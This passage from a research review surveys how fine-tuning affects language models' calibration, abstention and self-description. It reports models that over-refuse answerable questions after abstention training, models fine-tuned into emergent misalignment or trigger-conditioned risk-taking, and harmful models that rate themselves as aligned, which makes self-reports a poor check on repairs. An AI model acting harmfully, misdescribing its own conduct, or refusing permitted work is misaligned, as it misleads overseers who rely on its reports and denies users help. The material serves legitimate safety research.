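| STM | 53.8% | +0.6 | −0.7 | +1.9 |

STM kept stated confidence closest to its original quality, but the model learned almost nothing: its accuracy on the new facts barely rose from 53.5%, where it stood before training. LoRA damaged stated confidence as much as ordinary fine-tuning did, even though it trains far fewer weights.

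Much of the 14.7-point rise under ordinary fine-tuning could come from lower accuracy alone. If the model had stated 90% confidence in every answer both before and after training, a 13.9-point fall in accuracy would have raised the Brier score by 11.1 points. That would still be a failure of self-knowledge, because the model's confidence would not have fallen as its answers got worse.

FINCH gives clearer evidence that stated confidence can deteriorate separately. By the same reasoning, a 2.6-point fall in accuracy could explain at most 2.6 of the 9.1 points. The rest would have to come from changes in the confidence the model stated or in which answers it got right. FINCH protected the model's general abilities almost completely, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the damage. However, Prashant and colleagues measured stated confidence in only one small model, and each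 test followed a single round of fine-tuning.

### What later work found after GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that preference training worsened GPT-4's calibration, and researchers still cite it for that finding. The result concerned only the probabilities of one model, now several generations old. Newer studies have tested more models and distinguished a model's probabilities from the confidence stated in its answers.

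*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open models before and after their developers trained them as assistants. On multiple-choice questions, this training raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 points but raised the expected calibration error of the answer probabilities by 13.1 points. When the researchers asked for confidence as a percentage, the average error was 0.39 for the original models and 0.61 for the assistants in their normal chat format.

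Part of the problem was how the researchers asked for confidence. The assistants' stated confidence in the same answer was about 18 points higher when it was presented as their own than when it was presented as the user's. Presenting the model's answer as the user's therefore improved calibration without retraining. So stated confidence can change a lot while the weights, and therefore what the model knows, stay the same.

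Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, explain why pretraining might produce good calibration. They sampled several answers to a question, grouped those with the same meaning, and treated the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. Suppose that share is 70% on a set of questions, but the model is right on only 60% of them. The model could reduce its prediction error by lowering the probability of its most common answers, so pretraining pushes it to do so.

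To make that correction, the model has to estimate, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. This is close to the self-prediction that Binder's group studied. Nakkiran and colleagues found that pretrained models were well calibrated when they answered briefly, but not when they reasoned at length first. Preference training replaces the goal of predicting text accurately, and a model trained that way was clearly miscalibrated. A version with only supervised fine-tuning was better calibrated.

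Supervised fine-tuning doesn't always disturb confidence much. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) reports that the match between confidence and accuracy on different types of task stayed largely stable through it, with one severe exception. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* reports that Llama-3.1-8B's stated confidence matched the uncertainty in its answer probabilities better after assistant training, and better again after LoRA fine-tuning.

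This finding is compatible with that of Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, who compared stated confidence with whether the answer was true. A model's stated confidence can match its internal confidence more closely and still be badly calibrated if that internal confidence is high for false answers.

### Training a model to report its confidence

If a model already has some internal signal of its uncertainty, training might teach it to put that signal into words. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) presents evidence for this view, reporting that most of the model's errors came with low confidence after such training. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers read an estimate of accuracy from a model's activations and steered its stated confidence to match, which improved calibration four- to sevenfold.

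*ConfTuner* (2025) uses the Brier score as a training goal. If an answer has a probability p of being right and the model states confidence f, the expected score is (f − p)² + p(1 − p). This is lowest when f equals p, so the model can't improve its expected score by exaggerating its confidence.

In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) sampled several of a model's answers to each question and measured how often the most common one appeared. They then calculated how often answers with that level of agreement were right, and trained the model to state the result as its confidence. On school mathematics problems, this training cut GPT-4.1-mini's expected calibration error from 0.75 to 0.04, with little change in accuracy.

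The benefit shrank on unfamiliar subjects. After training on three subjects together, the model's error fell from 0.23 to 0.18 on medical questions and from 0.33 to 0.20 on legal ones, but rose from 0.10 to 0.18 on TruthfulQA. Learning to state confidence in one answer also didn't help the model judge which of two questions it was more likely to get right, and learning to compare questions didn't help it state confidence. Training on both tasks together gave broader gains in GPT-4.1-mini, but Llama 3.1 70B was worse at comparing questions after this joint training than after training on comparisons alone.

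Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability they would give to the correct option. The correlation between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.04 to 0.73 on topics held out from training.

The first of those figures comes from confidence that the models stated in words, while the second comes from a probe, a small added component that turns a model's activations into a number. The researchers trained an adapter along with the probe. Because a model can't answer questions while that adapter is active, they scored the probe's predictions against the original model's accuracy. In effect, they built a good detector of what the original model knew, without teaching a working assistant to describe itself.

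Accuracy and output consistency both seemed to contribute to the trained confidence. Output consistency is how strongly the model favours one answer over the rest. Yax and colleagues calculate it as 1 − H/log M, where M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities. Consistency is 0 when all the options are equally likely and 1 when the model puts all its probability on one of them.

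When Qwen3.5-9B was trained on arithmetic, its confidence on similar questions correlated at 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. When it was trained on medical questions, its confidence on new medical topics correlated at 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency, so it was confident about many questions that it consistently got wrong. Across the ten models, the further a question was from the training data, the more closely confidence followed consistency instead of accuracy.

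Fine-tuning might affect the two signals differently. Consistency comes from the model's current beliefs, so confidence based on it could change as those beliefs change, much as self-simulation would let self-predictions change with behaviour. A learned record of which topics the model does well on would describe the old model until somebody retrained that record. Yax and colleagues did not test this, and they studied only small models that answered without reasoning first.

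Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, trained models to say whether they knew an answer, using a method called ESMA. It makes many slightly altered copies of a model, scores each on its answers and its claims to know them, and shifts the weights towards the copies that score best. To check that a model wasn't simply learning to say "yes" or "no" more often, the researchers used a measure called d′:

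d′ = Φ⁻¹(hit rate) − Φ⁻¹(false alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of its right answers that the model claims to know, and the false alarm rate is the share of its wrong answers that it claims to know. Φ⁻¹ converts each rate to a position on a normal curve. A d′ of 0 means the model's claims carry no information about which answers are right, and Park's group treats 1 as moderate. Training on general-knowledge questions raised d′ from 0.29 to 1.02 in a version of Qwen2.5 with 3 billion weights. The gains carried over to other datasets and languages, and to a prompt that allowed the model to answer "I don't know".

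In one ESMA experiment, fine-tuning a smaller Qwen model on half of a set of questions about invented events raised its accuracy on the whole set from 1% to 52%. But its d′ was still only 0.20, so learning the facts had barely helped it recognise which ones it knew. ESMA training on ordinary general-knowledge questions then raised d′ on the invented events to 0.65, even though the model had never been trained to judge its knowledge of them.

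In that experiment, Park and colleagues added the facts before the self-knowledge training. Like the groups led by Steyvers and Yax, they did not report what happens when a model learns to judge its confidence and then trains on something else. Retraining after each update might preserve the ability, but these experiments don't show how often a model would need it.

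## Fine-tuned models that stop saying they do not know

A model can also show that it doesn't know something by declining to answer. Researchers asked a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion weights whose death Kevin Farrell announced on 21 April 2025. It replied that it wasn't aware of any such announcement, which was reasonable because the death was Pope Francis's and happened after the model's training data ended. The researchers then fine-tuned copies of the model on questions about invented business contracts. When asked the same question, one copy answered "The death of a 14-year-old boy" and another answered "Ringo Starr's".

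In *SEAT*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) report this example and argue that fine-tuning makes unknown questions look familiar to the model. Another group found that a fine-tuned model still distinguished known from unknown questions internally but had mostly stopped saying when it did not know the answer. A lost habit like this should be easier to restore than lost knowledge, as with the self-predictions that Binder's group saw disappear.

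### New facts and wrong answers

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) had already found, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, that learning new facts can make a model hallucinate, or state falsehoods as fact, about things it used to know. They asked Google's PaLM 2-S thousands of questions, many times each, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts.

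The model learned the unknown facts slowly, and most of the harm came once it had learned them. With an even mixture, its accuracy on new test questions was 43.0% at the best stopping point but 38.8% after 50 passes through the data. Across all the mixtures, a simple formula predicted accuracy well:

accuracy (%) ≈ 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K and U are the known and unknown examples the model had learned, each as a share of the whole training set.

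Because the model attempted every question, this experiment measured how often it was wrong, not whether it had stopped saying "I don't know". In a further test, Gekhman and colleagues took the training questions the model didn't know the answers to and replaced their answers with "I don't know". The model then answered only 58.7% of the test questions, but it got 61.8% of those right, and longer training didn't lower that accuracy.

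A common explanation was that training on unknown facts teaches a model to guess. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found evidence against this as the main cause. They taught models invented facts about subjects whose names were either realistic, such as a city called "Bergadena", or random strings of characters. Realistic names caused a lot of forgetting, while random strings caused almost none, even with a million new facts. Training on either kind should have taught the models to guess, so the difference suggests that new facts interfere with stored facts about similar subjects. When Kaplan and colleagues penalised changes to the model's output probabilities, the loss of accuracy on old facts fell from about 15 points to 2.

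### Honesty that returned after 60 updates

In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (November 2025), Shi, Wang and colleagues tested whether fine-tuned models still recognise questions they should decline. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on general-knowledge questions (HotpotQA) and, separately, on medical exam questions (MedMCQA). Their five honesty tests mixed ordinary questions with unanswerable ones, such as those with a false premise (FalseQA) or about concepts that don't exist (NEC).

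They scored honesty in two ways. F1 combines precision P, the share of refusals that were justified, with recall R, the share of unanswerable questions that the model refused:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The refusal gap is the refusal rate on unanswerable questions minus the rate on answerable ones. It shows whether a model refuses selectively, which F1 can hide. If half the questions are unanswerable, a model that refuses everything gets an F1 of 67% but a refusal gap of zero.

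The model's honesty fell during fine-tuning on HotpotQA. When the researchers then trained the model on examples of saying "I don't know", its honesty rebounded sharply after only 60 gradient updates, which are small adjustments to the weights. They took this speed as a sign that the model had never lost the underlying ability.

They looked for that ability with linear probes, which classify each question by a weighted sum of the model's activations. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random unanswerable question above a random answerable one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe. Probes trained on the fine-tuned model separated the FalseQA questions well at every layer. Probes trained on the original model also worked on the fine-tuned one without adjustment, so fine-tuning had largely preserved the pattern the probes relied on.

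### Restoring part of the old model

Shi and colleagues then tried to repair the model by resetting some of its neurons. A neuron here is a group of weights that together compute one activation. Their method, HCNR, has four steps:

1. Estimate how much each neuron matters for honesty (h) and for the new task (t), using 128 examples of each. The estimate is the average squared gradient, which reflects how strongly a small change to the neuron's weights would affect the model's errors.
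2. Rank the neurons in each layer by h × log(h/t) and keep the top half. A neuron with h = 4 and t = 1 scores about 5.5, while one with h = 4 and t = 4 scores 0, because resetting it would probably damage the new task.
3. Pick the 40% of layers where fine-tuning changed these neurons most, and reset the neurons there to their earlier values.
4. Adjust the reset neurons so that they work properly alongside the neurons that keep their new values.

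The method changes about 20% of the model's weights. The table gives F1 and then the refusal gap for the HotpotQA model.

| Test | After fine-tuning | After training on "I don't know" | After HCNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| FalseQA | 56.5 / 23.3 | 68.6 / 20.9 | 68.3 / 17.6 |
| NEC | 35.5 / 13.8 | 68.3 / 8.9 | 71.9 / 35.8 |
| RefuNQ | 32.4 / 17.1 | 71.2 / 32.5 | 71.7 / 38.0 |
| KUQ | 68.5 / 50.1 | 80.4 / 53.8 | 82.9 / 62.0 |
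| SelfAware | 67.0 / 51.1 | 64.5 / 50.8 | 69.4 / 59.8 |

HCNR took about four minutes and lowered accuracy on HotpotQA only from 30.7% to 30.3%. On the MedMCQA model, it raised average F1 from 57.2 to 73.0. Shi and colleagues also report gains in other Llama, Qwen and Mistral models.

On FalseQA, both repairs raised F1 but narrowed the refusal gap, so the model was refusing more questions of every kind. Shi and colleagues also used FalseQA to assess honesty in the experiment with the 60-update rebound, so part of that rebound may have been a general increase in refusals. The other four tests are better evidence for HCNR because the refusal gap widened by 9 to 22 points.

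Honesty-Critical Neurons Restoration also depended less on the choice of neurons than its name implies. Resetting randomly chosen neurons and then adjusting them raised average F1 from 52.0 to 65.4, about two thirds of the gain from the full method.

### What the probes detected

A probe can succeed by using the wording of a question. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) examined SelfAware and KUQ, two of the tests that Shi's group used to score honesty. A classifier that saw only which words appeared in a question reached an AUROC of 0.94 on each. The answerable questions came from quiz collections and the unanswerable ones from elsewhere, so the two kinds differed in style.

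The activations carried some signal beyond wording. When Kamiński and colleagues removed everything that word use could predict, probes on six models still scored 0.81 to 0.92 on SelfAware. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) reports a probe that separated facts Llama-3.1-8B knew from facts it didn't, with an AUROC of 0.953, before the model had written anything. Question length alone gave at most 0.58.

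That probe comes closer to measuring self-knowledge than Shi's probes do, because whether a model knows a fact depends on the model. Shi's probes use false premises, which are faults in the question whichever model is asked. They therefore show that fine-tuning preserved the model's ability to recognize faulty questions, which is weaker evidence that it preserved the model's sense of what it knows.

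### Unknown questions that come to look familiar

Shen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to memorise new facts about invented contracts, invented authors or real news from the first half of 2025. They asked the models 187 questions about things that don't exist, such as the lifespan of a creature from "RYFUNOP". Both models said they didn't know before fine-tuning, but never did after ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights.

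To see what had changed inside Llama, the researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the few directions along which activations vary most. In the original model, questions about well-known facts clustered separately from questions about the invented contracts and authors. After the model was trained on the contracts, questions about the invented authors overlapped with those about well-known facts, although its training had never included those authors.

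The researchers also derived a limit on how far abstention can change:

|A(new) − A(old)| ≤ C × average ‖h(new) − h(old)‖

A is the model's average tendency to abstain on unknown questions, h is its final activation for a question, and C is a constant. Abstention can't change much unless these activations move. But the activations could move a long way and still differ between known and unknown questions, so the formula doesn't show that the model has lost that knowledge.

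SEAT is designed to limit how much training changes the activations for questions the model cannot answer. It freezes a random 80% of the weights and trains the rest. It also copies each training question, replaces the subject's name with a random invented one, and penalises the model if its output probabilities on the copy differ from the original model's. The original model would have responded that it did not know the invented name, so the penalty preserves that response. The penalty also discourages the kind of spillover between similar names that Kaplan and colleagues found.

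The table shows how often Llama and Qwen admitted they did not know the answers to the 187 questions, as judged by people. All four methods taught the new facts almost perfectly.

| Method | Contracts, Llama / Qwen | Authors, Llama / Qwen | News, Llama / Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| LoRA | 0% / 4.7% | 12.7% / 15.2% | 0% / 5.8% |
| Mixing in examples of abstaining | 80.6% / 63.9% | 48.7% / 73.3% | 65.4% / 78.0% |
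| SEAT | 95.4% / 100% | 97.7% / 99.4% | 97.7% / 100% |

Both parts of the method contributed. On the contracts, Llama abstained 80.6% of the time with frozen weights alone and 63.0% with the name penalty alone. SEAT models answered 99.1% of well-known factual questions correctly on average, so they hadn't learned to refuse everything.

### Whether the two results conflict

Shi and colleagues used a probe and found the boundary between answerable and unanswerable questions intact, while Shen and colleagues used principal component analysis and saw a similar boundary disappear. Two groups of activations that overlap in the few directions shown by principal component analysis can still be separable in another direction, and a probe is trained to find the direction that separates them best. Shen's group didn't train probes on its fine-tuned models, so the overlap doesn't establish that a probe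 would have failed.

The damage was also more severe in Shen's models than in Shi's. After fine-tuning on HotpotQA, Shi's model still refused unanswerable KUQ questions 50 percentage points more often than answerable ones. Shen's models had memorised their training facts almost perfectly and no longer abstained at all. Gekhman and colleagues found that fine-tuning does the most harm when a model fully learns facts it didn't previously know, so probes might do worse on Shen's models than on Shi's.

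One kind of change could also produce both results. Suppose a model declines to answer when an internal familiarity score is below 5, and known questions score 8 while unknown ones score 3. If fine-tuning adds 4 to every score, they become 12 and 7, and the model answers everything. Unknown questions now look familiar, as Shen and colleagues suggest. But a probe's AUROC wouldn't change, because it depends only on the order of the scores, and known questions still score higher.

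### How training can hide a fact without erasing it

*When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, October 2026) describes a shift of this kind in models' memory for facts. The paper is about spurious forgetting, in which a model stops producing knowledge it still stores.

Researchers trained a small model on invented biographies of two groups of people, A and B. For each type of fact, such as a person's home town, they split the possible answers in half and gave one half to each group. They then trained the model on new people whose answers all came from group B's half. The model's recall of facts about group A fell to 12%, partly recovered even though group A never reappeared in training, and then slowly declined.

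At the lowest point, the model still ranked the right answer first among group A's possible answers for 86% of the facts. Suppose the right answer is Boston, and the model scores Boston 8 and Denver 5, both from group A's half, and London 6, from group B's. If training adds 4 to every answer in group B's half, London scores 10 and the model gives the wrong city, but it still ranks Boston above Denver.

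Palit and colleagues split the change in a fact's answer scores, z, into two parts:

z(after) − z(before) = c + v

Here c is the average change across group A's facts of the same type, and v is the change specific to one fact. Subtracting c removed the collapse and left only the slow decline. The shared change had hidden the facts, and the changes specific to each fact were gradually erasing them.

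The recovery came from the way the network rescales its activations to a fixed size. After rescaling, a large shared shift shrinks the details that distinguish one fact from another. This helps at first, because the details for the new people still lead to wrong answers. Once the model has learned the right details, shrinking them hurts accuracy, so training reverses the shift.

The researchers found a similar collapse in OLMo 2 1B, a language model trained on real text. Its recall of 422 tested facts fell from 87% to 28% after 80 steps of training on invented people. Removing the strongest direction of change from each table of weights raised recall to 77%, while removing a random direction of the same size left it at 28%. The facts had therefore survived, and the researchers could identify and undo the change that blocked their recall. However, the edit also removed some of the new learning.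 After 400 steps of training on real products, it raised recall of the old facts from 55% to 79% but cut recall of the new ones from 100% to 66%.

Palit and colleagues didn't study abstention, so a shared shift is only a possible explanation for the results of Shi and Shen. Palit's work does show what evidence would help distinguish hidden knowledge from erased knowledge, since correct answers drop in both cases. Knowledge is probably hidden if the model still ranks the options correctly, or if undoing a shared change brings back many facts at once. Fast retraining is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge when the training examples teach the missing behaviour, as they did in Shi's 60-update test.

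### Ten updates on one question

*AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) tested a repair that gives the model very little to learn from. It used Qwen3 models as released, rather than models already damaged by fine-tuning. The 4-billion-parameter model's written reasoning often identified that a question lacked necessary information, but the model still made up an answer in 42.7% of those cases.

Their training used one question, about the cost of a payphone call, which left out the initial price per minute. A frozen copy of the model received an extra instruction to abstain if the question was unanswerable. The model being trained saw only the question, and each update moved its word probabilities towards those of the copy. After ten updates, it correctly declined 86.1% of unanswerable questions in mathematics, history and science, up from 47.0%, and made up an answer in only 4.5% of the cases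 where it had noticed a problem.

When Li and Gu restored the missing price and repeated the training, the model declined only 45.8% of unanswerable questions, so extra training alone couldn't explain the improvement. Probes built on the original model also separated answerable from unanswerable questions about equally well before and after the repair, with average AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.955. The model could already recognise the problem, and the training mainly taught it to act on that.

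The repair depends on the model already responding to an instruction to abstain. It also deals with information missing from the question, which a model may detect more easily than a gap in its own knowledge.

### Testing for a cheap repair

A model that stops admitting ignorance after an update may still have its self-knowledge. To check, a developer can first apply probes from the earlier checkpoint, then try a short repair and test the model on subjects the repair didn't cover. HCNR is an option for the repair if the developer kept the earlier weights.

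A fine-tuned model may still know what it doesn't know even when prompting fails to make it say so. Shi and colleagues put examples of appropriate uncertainty in the HotpotQA model's prompt, and its F1 on NEC fell from 35.5 to 8.6. With HCNR, the model scored 71.9 on the same test.

Training a model to abstain can also make it too cautious. *DeclineCraft* (2026) reports on a 7-billion-parameter model that developers had fine-tuned this way. It declined 89.7% of the questions it should have declined, up from 57.0%, but attempted only 42.7% of the answerable ones. Before that training, the model had correctly answered about half of the questions it now refused, so its refusals had become a poor guide to what it knew.

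## GPT-4.1 made harmful, then repaired, and asked about itself each time

Several groups have trained a habit into a model and then asked the model to describe it. One group then trained the habit away and asked again. After the retraining, some models rated themselves much less harmful than before, although their answers had improved only a little.

### Habits that the training data never named

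Betley and colleagues released the insecure-code experiment in January 2025 along with several others, and later work on behavioural self-awareness builds on them. In another, they fine-tuned models to choose the riskier of two options, such as a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller certain one. The training examples showed the choices but never labelled an option as risky. Other models learned to play Make Me Say, a game in which one player steers another into saying a secret word. The models could often describe these habits without any examples of them in the prompt.

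*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated the three experiments on open models, using the smallest possible LoRA adapter on a single layer. When asked questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?", the models gave answers that matched the trained habit 100% of the time for risky choices, 85% for insecure code, and 66% or 56% for the game, depending on the secret word.

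When the researchers pushed a model's activations in the direction learned from risky choices, it claimed to write insecure code in only about 20% of its answers. Pushing them in the direction learned from insecure code produced claims of risk-taking in about 10%. So the models weren't simply admitting to any fault.

A model may be able to give such reports without examining its behaviour. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that adapters trained on risky or safe choices add nearly the same pattern to the activations whatever the text. Adding one fixed pattern to Gemma 3 12B was enough to produce both the choices and the matching self-description. The words most closely associated with the "safe" pattern included "cautious" and several terms for reducing something. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model already represents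 the concept of risk, and that training strengthens this representation wherever the model uses it.

This explanation works less well for a habit that appears only under certain conditions. Wang and colleagues also trained Gemma to take risks only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. It learned this almost perfectly, but it was worse than the original model at reporting that it had a trigger. Betley's group had obtained better results on this task. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) calls untrained behavioural self-awareness unreliable and trains separate adapters to report learned habits.

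### Reporting how much a ceiling matters

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested whether models could report something more precise than a broad tendency. They invented preferences for 100 characters, each of whom made one kind of decision. Macbeth, for example, chose between flats that differed in five ways, including floor area and ceiling height. Each character always chose the option with the higher score:

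score = ω₁x₁ + ω₂x₂ + ω₃x₃ + ω₄x₄ + ω₅x₅

Here x₁ to x₅ are the option's features, put on a common scale, and ω₁ to ω₅ are weights drawn at random between −100 and 100. A weight of −80 on ceiling height means Macbeth strongly prefers low ceilings. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and its smaller version, GPT-4o-mini, on 50 choices by each character, without showing the models the weights.

They used each model's choices between new options to estimate the weights it had learned. In separate conversations, they asked the model to imagine being the character and report how heavily it weighed each feature. The reported and estimated weights correlated at 0.54 in GPT-4o and 0.50 in GPT-4o-mini. The original models' reports correlated with the same weights at only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about flats could not explain the result. The reports were still rough, since a correlation of 0.54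 accounts for only about 29% of the variation in the weights.

Plunkett and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. Correlations also rose for 100 new characters whose preferences the models had never been trained on, from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o-mini.

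This second round was itself an update and could have changed the models' choices. The researchers describe collecting new reports after it, but not new choices for the trained characters. The higher correlations for those characters are therefore probably between the new reports and earlier behaviour, as in an Orig score. Plunkett and colleagues also say they did not test whether the models introspect. Training on the choices might, as a side effect, have made the models tend to state the right weights.

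### Three sizes of GPT-4.1, before and after repair

In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects. The measured rate depends heavily on the questions. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026), Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions but 6% on a wider set of 48.

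In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) asked whether models notice when training makes them harmful and when further training reverses the change. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano on either 800 trivia questions with wrong answers or 6,000 programming tasks with insecure solutions. They then tried to repair each harmful model by training it further on correct answers to the same trivia questions, or on secure code.

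The researchers took three measurements of the original, harmful and repaired models:

- **Harmfulness.** They gave the model 320 prompts designed to draw out insults, stereotypes or dangerous advice. GPT-4.1 graded ten answers to each prompt, and only the most harmful one counted.
- **Intentions.** The model chose between a good and a bad course of action in hypothetical situations, such as whether to tell the truth when it conflicted with the model's goals.
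- **Self-assessment.** The model rated itself on six pairs of traits, including harmless or harmful and honest or dishonest. It did this by choosing a word, giving a number from 0 to 10, and agreeing or disagreeing with a statement. In a fourth, less direct format, it was told that harmless agents answer in French and harmful ones in German, and the researchers noted which language it used.

All scores run from 0 to 1, with 1 the most harmful or misaligned. On average, all three measures rose after the harmful training and fell after the repair. Across the 15 model versions, harmfulness and self-assessment had a rank correlation of 0.79, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Vaugrante and colleagues conclude that self-reports track a model's actual state and could help developers monitor it.

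### Better in their own account than in their conduct

The averages for the trivia models show a gap after repair. Their harmfulness went from 0.07 to 0.71 and then back only to 0.43, while their self-rated harmfulness went from 0.02 to 0.62 and then to 0.14. The share of the rise that the repair reversed is:

recovery = (harmful − repaired) / (harmful − original)

By this measure, conduct recovered by 44% (0.28/0.64) and the self-report by 80% (0.48/0.60). Vaugrante and colleagues give a base self-assessment of 0.04, but that figure is an average over all six traits. Using the six-trait average at every stage gives scores of 0.04 for the base model, 0.67 for the harmful model and 0.15 for the repaired model, which is a recovery of 83%.

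The table shows the original, harmful and repaired scores for each model, with self-assessment on the harmless–harmful scale alone.

| Training data and model | Harmfulness of answers | Recovery | Self-rated harmfulness | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, GPT-4.1 | 0.07, 0.80, 0.18 | 85% | 0.00, 0.64, 0.00 | 100% |
| Trivia, mini | 0.08, 0.60, 0.52 | 15% | 0.00, 0.59, 0.26 | 56% |
| Trivia, nano | 0.07, 0.73, 0.60 | 20% | 0.06, 0.63, 0.17 | 81% |
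| Code, GPT-4.1 | 0.07, 0.41, 0.17 | 71% | 0.00, 0.59, 0.08 | 86% |
| Code, mini | 0.08, 0.56, 0.32 | 50% | 0.00, 0.24, 0.31 | None |
| Code, nano | 0.07, 0.21, 0.23 | None | 0.06, 0.27, 0.31 | None |

The gap among the trivia models comes mainly from the two smaller ones. The repaired nano model and the unrepaired mini model were equally harmful, both scoring 0.60, but nano rated its own harmfulness at 0.17 and mini rated its own at 0.59. The repaired models' self-reports had moved back towards the original model's self-description faster than their behaviour had. They weren't stale, since a stale report would have described the harmful checkpoint. A general tendency for models to describe themselves too favourably could produce a gap in this direction.

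The code models show no such gap on average. Their behavior recovered by 47%, and their self-assessment recovered by 38% on the harm scale or 47% across all six traits. In the mini code model, however, harmfulness fell while self-rated harmfulness rose. This result is uncertain because the published standard deviation after repair is 0.00 on all six traits, which may mean that only one question format gave usable answers.

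A correlation of 0.79 can hide such failures because it includes the large difference between the original and harmful models. The rank correlation calculated from the published averages is about 0.78 among the six harmful models but only 0.41 among the six repaired ones, and with so few models, 0.41 could easily arise by chance. The self-reports were therefore a poor guide to which repairs had worked.

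### What the scores can exaggerate

Counting only the worst of ten answers can make a repair look less effective than it was. Suppose that half of a model's answers to a prompt are harmful and that repair cuts the share to 10%, an 80% reduction. The chance that at least one of ten answers is harmful falls only from 99.9% to 65%, a reduction of about 35%.

Part of the gap between behaviour and self-report might therefore come from comparing a model's worst answers with its average self-description. Vaugrante and colleagues analysed only the worst answers, so their results don't show how large this part is. A developer could still use their measure to check whether a repaired model can produce harmful answers, as the repaired mini and nano clearly could.

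Self-assessment scores near the middle of the scale are also hard to interpret. A model that answered at random would score about 0.5, so the harmful trivia models' average of 0.62 might partly reflect confusion. Confusion less easily explains why the same models chose the harmful option in 92% of the scenarios about harm, or why the full-sized one scored 0.89 on the scale from helpful to unhelpful.

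The trivia training also suggests a simpler explanation. A model that has learned to give wrong answers might say "harmful" because "harmless" seems to be the right answer, and training on right answers would reverse this. The model could then go back to calling itself harmless even if it remained willing to give dangerous advice.

Other experiments suggest that whether a repair appears to work depends on how researchers test it. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports low rates of misaligned answers in Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B after most kinds of repair. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good behaviour. The resulting model gave misaligned answers to only 0.1% of standard questions, but some misalignment returned when the prompt resembled the original coding data. A model repaired in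 this way might describe its usual behaviour correctly without recognising the misalignment that remains.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to remove misalignment almost at once, but that this apparent speed was largely an effect of differences in response length. When the researchers evened out the lengths, they could take models through repeated cycles of misalignment and repair. Asking such models about themselves in every cycle would test self-reports over more than the two rounds of updates that Vaugrante's group used.

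### Harmful models that call themselves aligned

*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026), a follow-up involving one of the same researchers, found a clearer failure. The team fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful data, then showed each resulting model descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which it resembled more.

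Models trained on bad advice about finance, medicine or extreme sports chose the misaligned description 96–100% of the time. The description fit, since the worst of their ten answers was harmful on 87–93% of the test prompts. Models trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice always chose the aligned description, even though their worst answers were harmful on 65%, 97% and 92% of the prompts, respectively. A developer relying on this question would have passed three of the six harmful models.

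The three models that called themselves aligned rated themselves between 0.28 and 0.41 on the scale from aligned to misaligned, compared with 0.04 for the original model. Their ratings had moved toward misaligned but were still nearer the aligned end. The same split appeared less sharply in Llama 3.1 70B.

Weckauff and colleagues also asked the models which of two answers they would be more likely to give. One was the model's own, and the other was invented to be harmless if the model's own was harmful, and vice versa. The insecure-code model picked its own answer 97% of the time when it was harmless but only 14% when it was harmful. The finance model picked its own answer 99% of the time when it was harmful but did no better than chance when it was harmless. Both models mostly picked the answer that fitted their general description of themselves, and neither seems to have recognised its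 own writing.

A model's description of itself could also change while its behavior barely did. The researchers trained one model on 600 examples of an assistant claiming to be conscious, and then on harmful advice. It rated itself as more misaligned than a model trained only on the harmful advice, although the two gave nearly the same share of harmful answers.

### One character behind conduct and self-report?

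Vaugrante's results could arise without the model observing its own behaviour. During pretraining, a model learns to write in the voices of many kinds of character, and later training makes it favour one of them. Training on bad advice might make it write as a generally malicious character, which would both give harmful answers and call itself harmful. Repair would bring back a well-behaved character that describes itself favourably.

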